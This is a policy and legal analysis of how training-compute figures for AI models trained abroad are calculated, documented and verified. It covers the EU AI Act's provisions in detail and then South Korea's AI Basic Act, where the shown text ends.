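# Record-keeping and border inspection of training-compute logs for AI systems built abroad

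## What a training-compute record is, and how a foreign model arrives

Several laws on artificial intelligence now impose duties based on how much computation went into training a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets rules for what it calls general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other firms' products. It presumes that such a model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Nobody can determine the number of operations from the finished model, so it has to come from records that the developer and its suppliers keep, often in another country. A state that relies on the number therefore needs to know whether it can require those records for a model trained abroad, and whether its officials can inspect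 them when the model arrives.

A language model consists mainly of its model weights, the numbers that training produces. Training begins with arbitrary values. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words or pieces of words, called tokens. Thousands of connected AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do the arithmetic over weeks or months. A single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/second measures a chip's speed. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A finished model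 contains no record of its training compute, so an official has to reconstruct the total from other documents.

### The records a large run leaves

A compute log is the set of records used to work out a model's training compute, and it is rarely one document. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, lists the records kept over six months in 2023 at Acme, a working datacenter with 4,704 GPUs in two clusters. The scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, stored each job's submission, start and end times, the chips it requested and how it ended. Monitoring tools sampled chip activity, memory, network traffic and power every 15 seconds. The engineers also kept the running output of the training programs and profiled some representative jobs in finer detail.

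Large runs stand out in such a log. In one of the two clusters, pretraining (the long first stage of training, on a very large body of text) made up 3.2% of jobs but took 94.0% of the chip time. An inspector could find these jobs quickly by sorting the log by GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour). Adding up the chip time for a whole run is harder. About 40% of Acme's jobs failed, and completed jobs used only 20 to 30% of the GPU resources. The work in a failed job is not necessarily wasted, because engineers save copies of the model as they go and restart from a good one. One training run can therefore be spread across many entries marked "failed" or "canceled", and a total of the completed jobs alone would miss most of the chip time.

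Scheduler entries also lack the facts that identify a model. Engineers keep them to run a cluster and did not design them as evidence. *OmniPilot* (2026), a paper on advising users how to run language models on shared chips, drew on a database of 500,000 jobs that held utilisation and exit status, but no model name, number format or tokens per second. The researchers could identify only 903 jobs as resembling vLLM, a common program for serving language models. For privacy reasons, they did not search the users' own job scripts. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) used a public trace from 17 clusters that has GPU-hours, chip types and start and end times, but no electrical power, and nearly every active GPU job in it has the status "Unknown". The researchers could match fewer than half of the trace's 77.83 million execution records to the records of scheduling delay, though for the last 75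 days they could match practically all the GPU-hours.

The developer has most of the information that the scheduler lacks. The developer's run settings give the model's size, the number format and the tokens per training step, and the program output gives the number of steps. A run of 1.25 million steps at 16 million tokens each processes 20 trillion tokens.

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider also holds some of the records. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) looked at what providers collect, partly by interviewing them. Providers already keep billing data (which hardware, for how many hours) and readings of power and network use, and some record how busy each chip is. They do not normally see the customer's code, training data or run settings. Bills are good outside evidence of chips and hours because customers can hardly alter them. But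 a bill gives only an upper limit on the compute used for any one model, since the customer may have split the hours among several runs or left chips idle.

That second firm is not always independent. Some leading developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a provider. A public project can have a similar arrangement. The Swiss model Apertus was trained on Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 AI chips. The first technical report, *Apertus* (2025), explains that the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre operates Alps, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the centre also leads the project with two universities. The developer, the cloud provider and the data centre may also each be in a different country, so a state asking for "the log" may be asking three firms under three legal systems.

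The power supplier is the party furthest removed from the model. Twenty thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, at their rated 700 watts each, draw 14 megawatts before cooling, which any utility would notice. But the utility's meter covers the whole site, and the reading would look similar if the chips spent the quarter answering customers' questions instead of training. Power use also does not rise in proportion to computing performance, as Heim and colleagues point out, so even a reading for a single machine needs calibration.

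| Record | Usual holder | What it shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run settings, program output, saved model copies | Developer | Model size, tokens, number format, restarts | Runs that the developer leaves out |
| Job-scheduler entries | Whoever operates the cluster | Chips per job, start and end times | Which model the job trained |
| Chip monitoring | Cluster operator, some cloud providers | How hard the chips worked | What the work was for |
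| Bills | Cloud provider and developer | Chip type, number and hours | How the customer divided the hours |
| Power and network readings | Data centre | Load over time, traffic between machines | The exact number of operations |
| Electricity meter | Power supplier | Consumption of the site | Everything inside the site |

### Two ways to the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two methods of estimating training compute. One works from the hardware:

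C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/second, and U the utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips reached. For example, a run might use 20,000 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation, with a peak of 989 teraFLOP/second per chip (989 trillion operations a second, the figure the guidelines use for an H100). Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the run takes 1.56 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 43.2 million GPU-hours. At full speed the chips would do 1.54 × 10^26 FLOP, so at 40% utilisation they do about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

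The other method ignores the chips and counts the work that the model required:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (here, the number of weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass that works out the corrections takes roughly four more. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The approximation holds for dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters, so P counts only those in use.

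The two results differ by about 3%. One is based on bills and scheduler entries and the other on run settings and data records, so an inspector can check them against each other. The example is tidy, though, with a utilisation figure that fits.

The two formulas can give very different results on real records. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that training the model on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay took 574,564 H100 GPU-hours and about 2.3 trillion tokens, counting multiple passes over the data. With 7 billion parameters, 6 · P · D comes to about 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The hardware formula, assuming 40% utilisation, gives 8.2 × 10^23, more than eight times as much. For the two to agree, average utilisation must have been around 5%. Restarts, slow stretches or test runs booked to the same account might explain that,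 but the published totals are not detailed enough to tell which. The gap matters legally because the two results fall on either side of 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the European Commission starts to regard a language model as general-purpose.

One of the guidelines' worked examples has a similar oddity. For a language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 GPU-hours of training, it gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation. By the other formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach that total, three times the largest training set in the same list. Assuming the utilisation can therefore make the estimate unreliable, and an inspector should want a measured figure.

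It also has to be the right measurement. The median "GPU utilization" in Acme's two clusters was 97% and 99%, but that common monitoring figure records how much of the time a chip was doing anything at all, and *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* warns that it can be a weak indicator. Using 99% in the worked run raises the total from 6.2 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. H can mislead in the same way, because an H100's peak roughly doubles when the program switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and the number format is among the things missing from the scheduler database in *OmniPilot*.

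### What the delivered model reveals

A model's weights reveal only part of the information needed to calculate its training compute, so a state cannot rely on testing the model on arrival alone and also needs the foreign records. Anyone who has the file can count the parameters, P, and can usually work out the model's layout and the number format of the stored copy.

An inspector cannot work out D, the number of training tokens, from the size of the model file. Training adjusts the numbers already in the file without adding any, so the file is as large after 20 trillion tokens as after two trillion. A dense model with 500 billion parameters passes the EU's 10^25 threshold at about 3.3 trillion tokens, so two files of identical size can fall on either side of it. Testing how capable the model is helps only a little, because a strong model may have been trained with more computation or may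 just be more recent. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms add the equivalent of a doubled compute budget every nine months.

The file doesn't record N, L or U either, and it may not show the earlier training that a model builds on. For example, Xu and colleagues made Apertus 1.5 by taking the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.0, which had trained on 15 trillion tokens, and training it on about 2 trillion more. By the formula 6 · P · D, the continuation used about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP and the original run about 6.3 × 10^24. An inspector who had only a perfect log of the later run would see less than an eighth of the total compute.

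Developers also use computation that never ends up in the delivered weights. They train several versions and keep the best, generate artificial training text, and train large "teacher" models whose answers a smaller model learns to copy. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. The paper objects that this figure left out the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. It recommends that developers count everything a project used and file an itemised report that an auditor can check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would leave out discarded branches, which the paper treats as a loophole.

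Estimates of "training compute" usually cover only the final pretraining run. For Apertus 1.5, that would leave out the finetuning, reinforcement learning and preference alignment that Xu and colleagues describe as later stages. The narrower count has some merit, because it is easier to define where one training run ends than where a research programme does. No agreed standard exists, though the EU has written its own rules on what to count. Under any of these definitions, the total has to be calculated from the log.

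### Four forms of arrival

A foreign-built system is one trained outside the state that wants the records, whoever owns it. It arrives when it becomes available in that state, which can happen in four ways, only two of which pass through customs.

- **Goods containing a model.** A car, a robot or a phone may have a model stored in its electronics. The goods pass through customs, where an officer can hold the shipment and read the import papers. Those papers describe a car. The model inside may be a small one that learned from a much larger teacher, and the teacher stays abroad.
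- **A carried drive.** At two bytes per parameter, the 500-billion-parameter model from the worked run fills one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The traveller or the parcel passes a customs officer. Whether the officer may open the files is a matter of search law, and encryption may make them unreadable anyway.
- **A download.** The weights travel over a network from a foreign server, and no customs officer sees them. Apertus 1.5 reaches users like this, through the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where they first have to accept a use policy. That step does leave a record of who took the file, but a private one.
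- **An online service.** The weights stay in a data centre abroad. The user's question goes out and the answer comes back. No customs officer is involved and no file enters the country, so officials there cannot even count the parameters.

The European Commission gives nine examples of how a general-purpose model can reach the EU market, including software libraries, cloud services, chatbots and app stores. Only one is a physical copy. A single product can also receive models in more than one way. For example, a car may clear the port with one model on board and download a replacement a month later, so the officer will have inspected a model the car no longer uses.

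The log does not have to travel with the model in any of the four cases. It stays with the developer, the cloud provider and the data centre unless a law requires someone to produce it. The first question about any legal regime is therefore whether it can require a company that may have no office in the country to produce records of work done elsewhere.

A duty to keep a log is of little use if officials cannot see the log. It may be on a server abroad, and the holder may refuse to hand it over or be forbidden to do so by its own government. A developer may also publish its figures without any legal duty, as the Apertus project does.

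An official who has the log still has to determine whether it is true. If the developer in the worked run had reported 6% utilisation instead of 40%, the total would have fallen to 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. The Lucie figures suggest that an honest developer could report utilisation that low.

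## The EU AI Act: records for general-purpose models built abroad

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the company is based outside Europe and does all its training there. The Act calls this company the model's provider. For example, a developer in Canada with no European office might train a dense language model with 500 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. The formula 6 · P · D gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a little under the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

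The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its best-known changes postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a non-profit's copy of the official text, lists only one change to the chapter on general-purpose models, in a paragraph on who assesses the voluntary codes of practice. Providers' duties therefore remain as the EU adopted them in 2024, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated version, shows them unchanged. The Omnibus also did not change the articles on information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and fines for these models.

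### When a model is on the EU market

A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Canadian developer could keep the weights in Montreal and send only answers to European customers, and the Act would still apply. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer also places a model on the market by offering it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' programs use the model, or by uploading it to a public repository. The developer remains the provider even if another company runs the repository. A model that a company uses only internally can also count as placed on the market if the process it is used in is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

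A model can also reach the EU through another company. Suppose the Canadian developer licenses its model to a software company in Japan, which builds it into a product and sells the product in France. The Commission then considers the model to be on the EU market and the Canadian developer to be its provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly ruling out any use of its model in the EU. If the Japanese company sells there anyway, it becomes the provider and has to document a training run that it did not carry out. It would have to get the compute figures from the Canadian developer by contract.

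### A figure and an explanation

Article 53 requires the provider to write technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and to keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the computation used in training (for example, in FLOP), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The provider submits the documentation only on request, either to a national authority or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

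Article 52 also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes 10^25 FLOP, or after the provider learns that it will. Under the guidelines, the provider should make a first estimate before the main pretraining run begins, because developers have to plan and reserve chips in advance. No log exists at that point, so the notified figure can be a forecast. The notification has to give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations.

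Under the guidelines, a provider whose estimate is below 10^25 should closely monitor its actual and expected compute during training and for as long as the model is in use. This is the closest the EU's rules come to requiring a running log, but the guidelines do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on its own interpretation.

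The early notice requirement is hard to reconcile with another part of Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A foreign developer that has not yet decided whether to sell in Europe could argue that it need not give notice until it decides. The guidelines do not address that argument.

A developer can meet these duties with summary documentation. Both articles require a total and a description of the method, and the developer can calculate the total from its run settings without the scheduler log. The chapter on general-purpose models does not mention scheduler entries, chip readings or bills.

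The Commission could require more documentation without a new law. Article 53 empowers it to set methods for measuring compute and energy, so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". It could use this power to require providers to measure utilisation instead of assuming a figure. The article also empowers it to amend Annex XI as the technology develops, and it could perhaps use that power to add a list of supporting records. Parliament and the member states' governments would have three months to object.

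### A representative and a ten-year file

Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before it places a model on the EU market. The representative is a person or company in the EU that acts for the provider under a written mandate. It checks that the technical documentation exists and that the provider has met its other duties, and keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. When the AI Office makes a reasoned request, the representative must supply all the information needed to show compliance, and officials can deal with it instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

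This solves much of the problem of a company with no office in Europe. The AI Office can send its request to an address in, say, Dublin, where a copy of the documentation is already kept. But the ten-year rule covers only the documentation. The chapter does not require the Canadian developer to keep the scheduler entries, chip readings and bills behind its figure for any period. The developer could work out the total, send it to the representative in Dublin and let the cluster's logs expire, so that nobody could check the figure three years later.

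### The exemption for open models

Providers of some freely available models do not have to prepare the technical documentation or appoint a representative. To qualify, the provider must license the model so that anyone can obtain, use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The Commission adds that the provider may not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. A licence that allows only research use does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The exemption does not require the provider to publish the training compute.

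The exemption ends when a model presents systemic risk, so whether an open developer has to document its compute can depend on how much compute it used. If the Canadian developer released its model openly and had actually used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, Article 53 would not require it to document its compute. If it had actually used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have needed both the documentation and the representative all along, and the missing documentation would have shown that the exemption did not apply.

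The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 is not far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, at about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP including the training run for Apertus 1.0. Anyone can calculate this because the project publishes its parameter and token counts. A developer of an open model could keep its token count private and still claim the open-source exemption.

### What the Commission counts

The guidelines count compute in two ways. The indicative level for classifying a model as general-purpose is 10^23 FLOP, and only computation that directly updates the weights counts towards it. The systemic-risk threshold uses a cumulative count, which generally includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

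| Computation | In the cumulative count? | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other steps that update the weights | Yes | Every operation counts equally, whatever the number format |
| Generating synthetic training text that stays private | Yes | Discarded samples count: if a developer generates 100 and uses 10, it counts all 100 |
| Earlier training of weights that the model starts from or merges | Yes | Apertus 1.5 has to include the run behind Apertus 1.0 |
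| Generating synthetic text that anyone can access | No | It may be impossible to tell from other public text |
| Training the "teacher" in distillation | No | A smaller model learns from the teacher's answers |
| Training auxiliary models | No | An example is a reward model, which scores answers during later training |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its faults |
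| Research that only taught the engineers something | No | This covers failed experiments with synthetic text |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | The chips do perform these operations |

A developer must count the computation a teacher model uses to generate private training text, but may leave out the computation used to train the teacher. For EU purposes, this settles the dispute that Casper and colleagues raised over DeepSeek-V3 in favour of the lower number. A company could therefore use most of its computation to train a teacher that it never sells, and deliver a small student model well under 10^25 operations.

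Recomputation makes it harder to check the compute figure against chip readings. Training programs often discard intermediate results to free memory and recalculate them when needed. If a program repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, so a total based on everything the chips did would be a third too high. An official would need the run settings to know whether to correct for this.

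The guidelines' lists also don't cover crashes or restarts, the messiest part of real logs. Training steps lost in a crash updated the weights at the time, but those updates are not in the model that the developer delivered. With as many failed jobs as at Acme, two honest developers could get noticeably different totals from the same log.

Companies often continue training a model that another company built. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats such a company as a new provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. A new provider has to document only its own modification, so if companies in several countries train a model in turn,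 no single file has to contain all the records.

### A margin of 30%

Providers may estimate compute by any method, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If the Canadian developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total may be anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, a range that includes the 10^25 threshold. The same is true of any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, which a dense model with 500 billion parameters would reach with between 2.6 and 4.8 trillion training tokens.

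The presumption in Article 51 depends on the computation the developer actually used, whereas the guidelines call for notification when the provider's estimate reaches the threshold. If the true total were 1.17 × 10^25, the Canadian model would be presumed to have systemic risk, even though its developer had followed the guidelines in not sending a notification. A fine requires intent or negligence, so the developer should not be fined if its estimate was honest and within the margin. It would still have to carry out the risk assessments and report incidents, as the classification requires.

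Because of the margin, the explanation behind the figure matters more than the figure itself. The Commission expects providers to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty. If the developer used the hardware formula and assumed 40% utilisation, but the true utilisation was 52%, the total would rise to 1.17 × 10^25. An official would need the list of assumptions, as well as the total, to know to ask for measured utilisation. Near the threshold, a summary is not enough, and the official needs the underlying records.

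The exact number is not decisive, because exceeding 10^25 only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but must prove it. The Commission also considers how far above the threshold the model is. A developer that lowered its estimate to 9 × 10^24 would avoid the automatic duty to notify, but the Commission could still classify a strong model as one with systemic risk.

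### Requests, evaluations, measures and fines

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it request the provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, the Commission has to state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. It also has to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

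This power is officials' best route to a raw training log. The Commission could request the scheduler entries, chip monitoring data and cloud bills for a run, provided it can explain why it needs them to check the compute figure. That should not be hard for a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. But the request goes only to the provider, so the Commission would see records held by the cloud company or the foreign data centre only as the provider passes them on. A request also cannot recover a log that the provider has deleted, and the chapter did not require the provider to keep one.

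Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the information it has received is insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks. Article 93 lets it ask the provider to make changes, including measures to reduce a risk, or to restrict or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can be fined for breaching their duties, ignoring a request for information, answering it falsely or refusing access for an evaluation.

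The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. A case may therefore concern training that took place long before, and the developer might need its logs from that time. How much a fine deters a foreign company depends on what it could lose in Europe. A developer with European subscribers could lose revenue, but one that gives its weights away from a server in Canada may have no European assets, and a recall would not remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

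### Weights, source code and hosting infrastructure

Article 92 provides for access through APIs or other technical means, including source code, which left it unclear until the summer of 2026 how deep an evaluation could go. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access may include the model weights, the source code, internal access, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The provider must grant access within the time limit and may not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

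Training logs are not on the list, and it seems safer to read the implementing regulation as not covering them. Article 92 grants access to a *model*, and everything on the list is either part of the model or used to run it, which a log of a finished run is not. An implementing regulation can only fill in the details of the Act and cannot extend it. The regulation arguably covers logs anyway, because the list is open-ended, the developer's own engineers can open the logs, and an evaluation may also serve to check compliance, which includes having a correct compute figure. The Commission can manage with the narrower reading because it can ask for a log by name under Article 91. The regulation mentions logging only where it allows the Commission to require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

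The listed items would still help an official check a compute figure. The source code may contain the run settings, including whether the program recomputes intermediate results. The official could work out the total compute from those settings, the weights and the number of training steps.

A training site abroad is harder for officials to reach. Hosting infrastructure is the equipment that serves the finished model to users, and it may not be where the model was trained. Even if one building served both purposes, the training ended months earlier and the chips are now doing other work. Access also depends on the provider granting it, usually over a network. The regulation gives officials no right to enter a building, question a technician or take away a disk.

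The Omnibus, also adopted in July 2026, contains such a power. Under the new Article 75a, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy, AI Office staff may enter a company's premises, examine and copy its records on any medium, question employees and seal rooms. The AI Office may also order a company to retain data and documents. But the article applies to certain AI *systems*, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, and does not extend to the duties on models. The right of entry also covers only premises "located in the Union".

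A large American developer with a chatbot and an office in Dublin might still face an inspection. Inspectors would need to suspect a breach of the rules on the chatbot before entering the office. They could then examine records "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored", but the article does not specify whether that includes files on a server in Texas that staff in Dublin can open. The Canadian developer has no European premises for them to enter.

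The implementing regulation lets the Commission act before a case begins. In urgent cases, it may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act. This power is the regulation's closest equivalent to a hold at the border. It requires a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a missing compute log would hardly amount to that on its own. The order also binds the provider but does not physically stop a file, so it would work well on an online service, which the provider can switch off for European users, but poorly on weights already in circulation.

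### Trade secrets and burden

Providers have reasonable grounds to resist handing over raw logs. A full log shows how many chips a developer has, how well it uses them, which experiments it abandoned, and how it set up the run that worked. Competitors spend a great deal of money to learn these things. Records from a rented cluster may also reveal the cloud company's business. An authority that collected logs and weights from every leading developer would be an attractive target for thieves. The Commission can also have a provider's access logs switched off, and the provider could not then establish what the evaluators had opened.

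The burden could also be considerable. At Acme's rate of one reading every 15 seconds, a 90-day run on 20,000 chips produces about 10 billion readings for each quantity measured. A provider would have to store them, find the relevant ones and explain those to officials, and perhaps do the same for several governments with different counting rules.

The Act protects providers' secrets by restricting what officials may do with them. Article 53 applies the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to all information obtained under it, "including trade secrets", so a provider cannot refuse to hand over information just because it is secret. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, outside experts must keep what they see confidential, have proper security in place and be independent of the provider. To check independence, the Commission looks at contracts over at least the previous 12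 months. The provider may object to a particular expert.

If the Commission brings a case against one company using documents from another, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted versions, and they may not pass them on to the company. However, the Commission may disclose a business secret if it finds an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the owner a week to object. It may also use whatever it needs to prove a breach.

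These rules address the fear of competitors fairly well but do less about theft. The risk of theft depends on how much data the Commission collects and how well it guards that data. The Commission could reduce the risk by examining logs on the provider's own systems, or by asking for daily totals instead of every reading. Daily totals would also reduce the burden on providers, and they are detailed enough for the hardware formula. The Commission chose training compute as a criterion partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily, and the 30% margin allows for cases where they cannot. The EU conceded in a recital of the Omnibus that compliance for high-risk systems had become more burdensome than expected, but it left the documentation duties for general-purpose models unchanged.

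### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information at the end of August 2026 (29 August according to Mondaq, though accounts differ), less than a month after its powers began. In one set, on safety and security, the Office asked about protection of the models, independent outside evaluations and monitoring once a model is on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. The Office asked them for those summaries and for an account of how they comply with copyright law.

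Training compute appears in neither description, but the requests are not public and may have included a question about it. The choice of subjects is understandable, because an official can see from a company's website that its data summary is missing but cannot spot a wrong compute figure without asking for the calculation behind it.

In November the Commission went back to two of the largest American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, after a series of widely reported safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news outlet Rapporteur, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, but the newsletter again mentions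 no questions about compute.

The same month, the campaign and research groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter on the subject to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government. They wrote it with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, such as those about compute use and evaluation results. They also call on the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

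The signatories are campaigning for stricter enforcement, but they describe the compute rules accurately. The provider chooses the method, makes the estimate, judges its own margin of error and decides whether it has to notify. To verify the Canadian developer's 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission would need staff who could recalculate the total from the scheduler entries, measured utilisation and token counts. It can already request those records under Article 91. The developer would supply nearly all the records used in the check, because the Commission's powers over general-purpose models don't let it demand records directly from the cloud provider or the data centre.

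## South Korea, California and New York: duties on developers who serve the market

South Korea, California and New York also have laws that set training-compute thresholds and apply to developers based elsewhere. All three set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. None of these laws clearly requires developers to keep their compute logs, and officials in these jurisdictions have weaker means of obtaining them than the European Commission has.

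A hypothetical developer in São Paulo has no office in South Korea or the United States. It earned $900 million last year and sells a chatbot online to customers in South Korea, California and New York. The chatbot runs on a dense model with one trillion parameters. Pretraining on 16 trillion tokens took 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula 6 · P · D, just under the threshold of 10^26. The developer then used another 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards its good answers, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^26.

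### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, a day after the president signed the decree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. The Act covers AI systems abroad if they affect users or markets in South Korea, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. An official of the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, told an industry meeting in January that a company could not escape the Act by moving abroad if it kept serving Korean customers, ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 시행 보름 앞으로…업계 '준비 부족' 토로* (2026) reported.

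Article 32, which contains the compute rule, requires a company to identify, assess and reduce the risks of a covered system throughout its life, and to submit the results to the ministry. The Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, in *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), lists three conditions that a system must meet to be covered. Its cumulative training compute must be at least 10^26 FLOP, it must use the most advanced AI technology, and it must pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's basic rights. The Brazilian developer could therefore concede that it used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but argue that its model fails the second condition because it is a year behind the leaders.

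The head of the ministry's AI policy office said in January that no model in Korea or abroad then met the test, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026). He described the duty as a precaution for much more powerful future systems. Some models may still have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, since a model can do so and fail one of the other conditions.

The Korean test also applies to an AI system, whereas the EU and the two American states count the compute of a model. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines a system by what it does, which is to infer predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given objective. One product can contain several models. If a chatbot passed its questions among three models, each trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, no single model would reach the threshold,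 but together they would total 1.5 × 10^26. It is unclear whether a company has to add them up. At the January meeting, a specialist from the industry group Startup Alliance complained that cumulative compute is almost impossible to measure for a system, and asked the ministry to apply the test to models instead.

The ministry's draft guidelines of September 2025 offer three ways to calculate training compute, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*: a theoretical estimate, an empirical or statistical estimate, and an estimate from hardware logs. The first presumably resembles 6 · P · D. The guidelines are not binding, and a developer that can choose the theoretical method does not need its logs for the calculation.

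A draft notice that accompanied the guidelines sets deadlines for filing the safety results. The first filing is due three months after confirmation. Later filings are due every year, and also within a month of a material change and within seven days of a serious incident. The notice was still a draft in August 2026, when BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, submitted comments.

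The clearest retention period in the Korean rules is five years, but it applies to high-impact AI, a separate category covering systems used in sensitive fields such as medical devices, loan decisions and hiring. Companies must keep documents on their risk management, explanations to users, user protection and human oversight. These documents could be complete without any figures on training. For systems above the compute line, Baker Botts mentions that companies should retain records and cooperate with verification, but it doesn't say how long to keep the records or list what they should include.

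A foreign company with no address or office in Korea has to appoint a domestic representative if it is large enough. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, gives three alternative thresholds:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) from AI services in the previous year;
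- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year.

The Brazilian developer meets the first. Its representative would submit the Article 32 results and deal with the ministry over high-impact AI. Shin & Kim's list of the representative's tasks does not include holding a technical file, which the EU's authorised representative must do.

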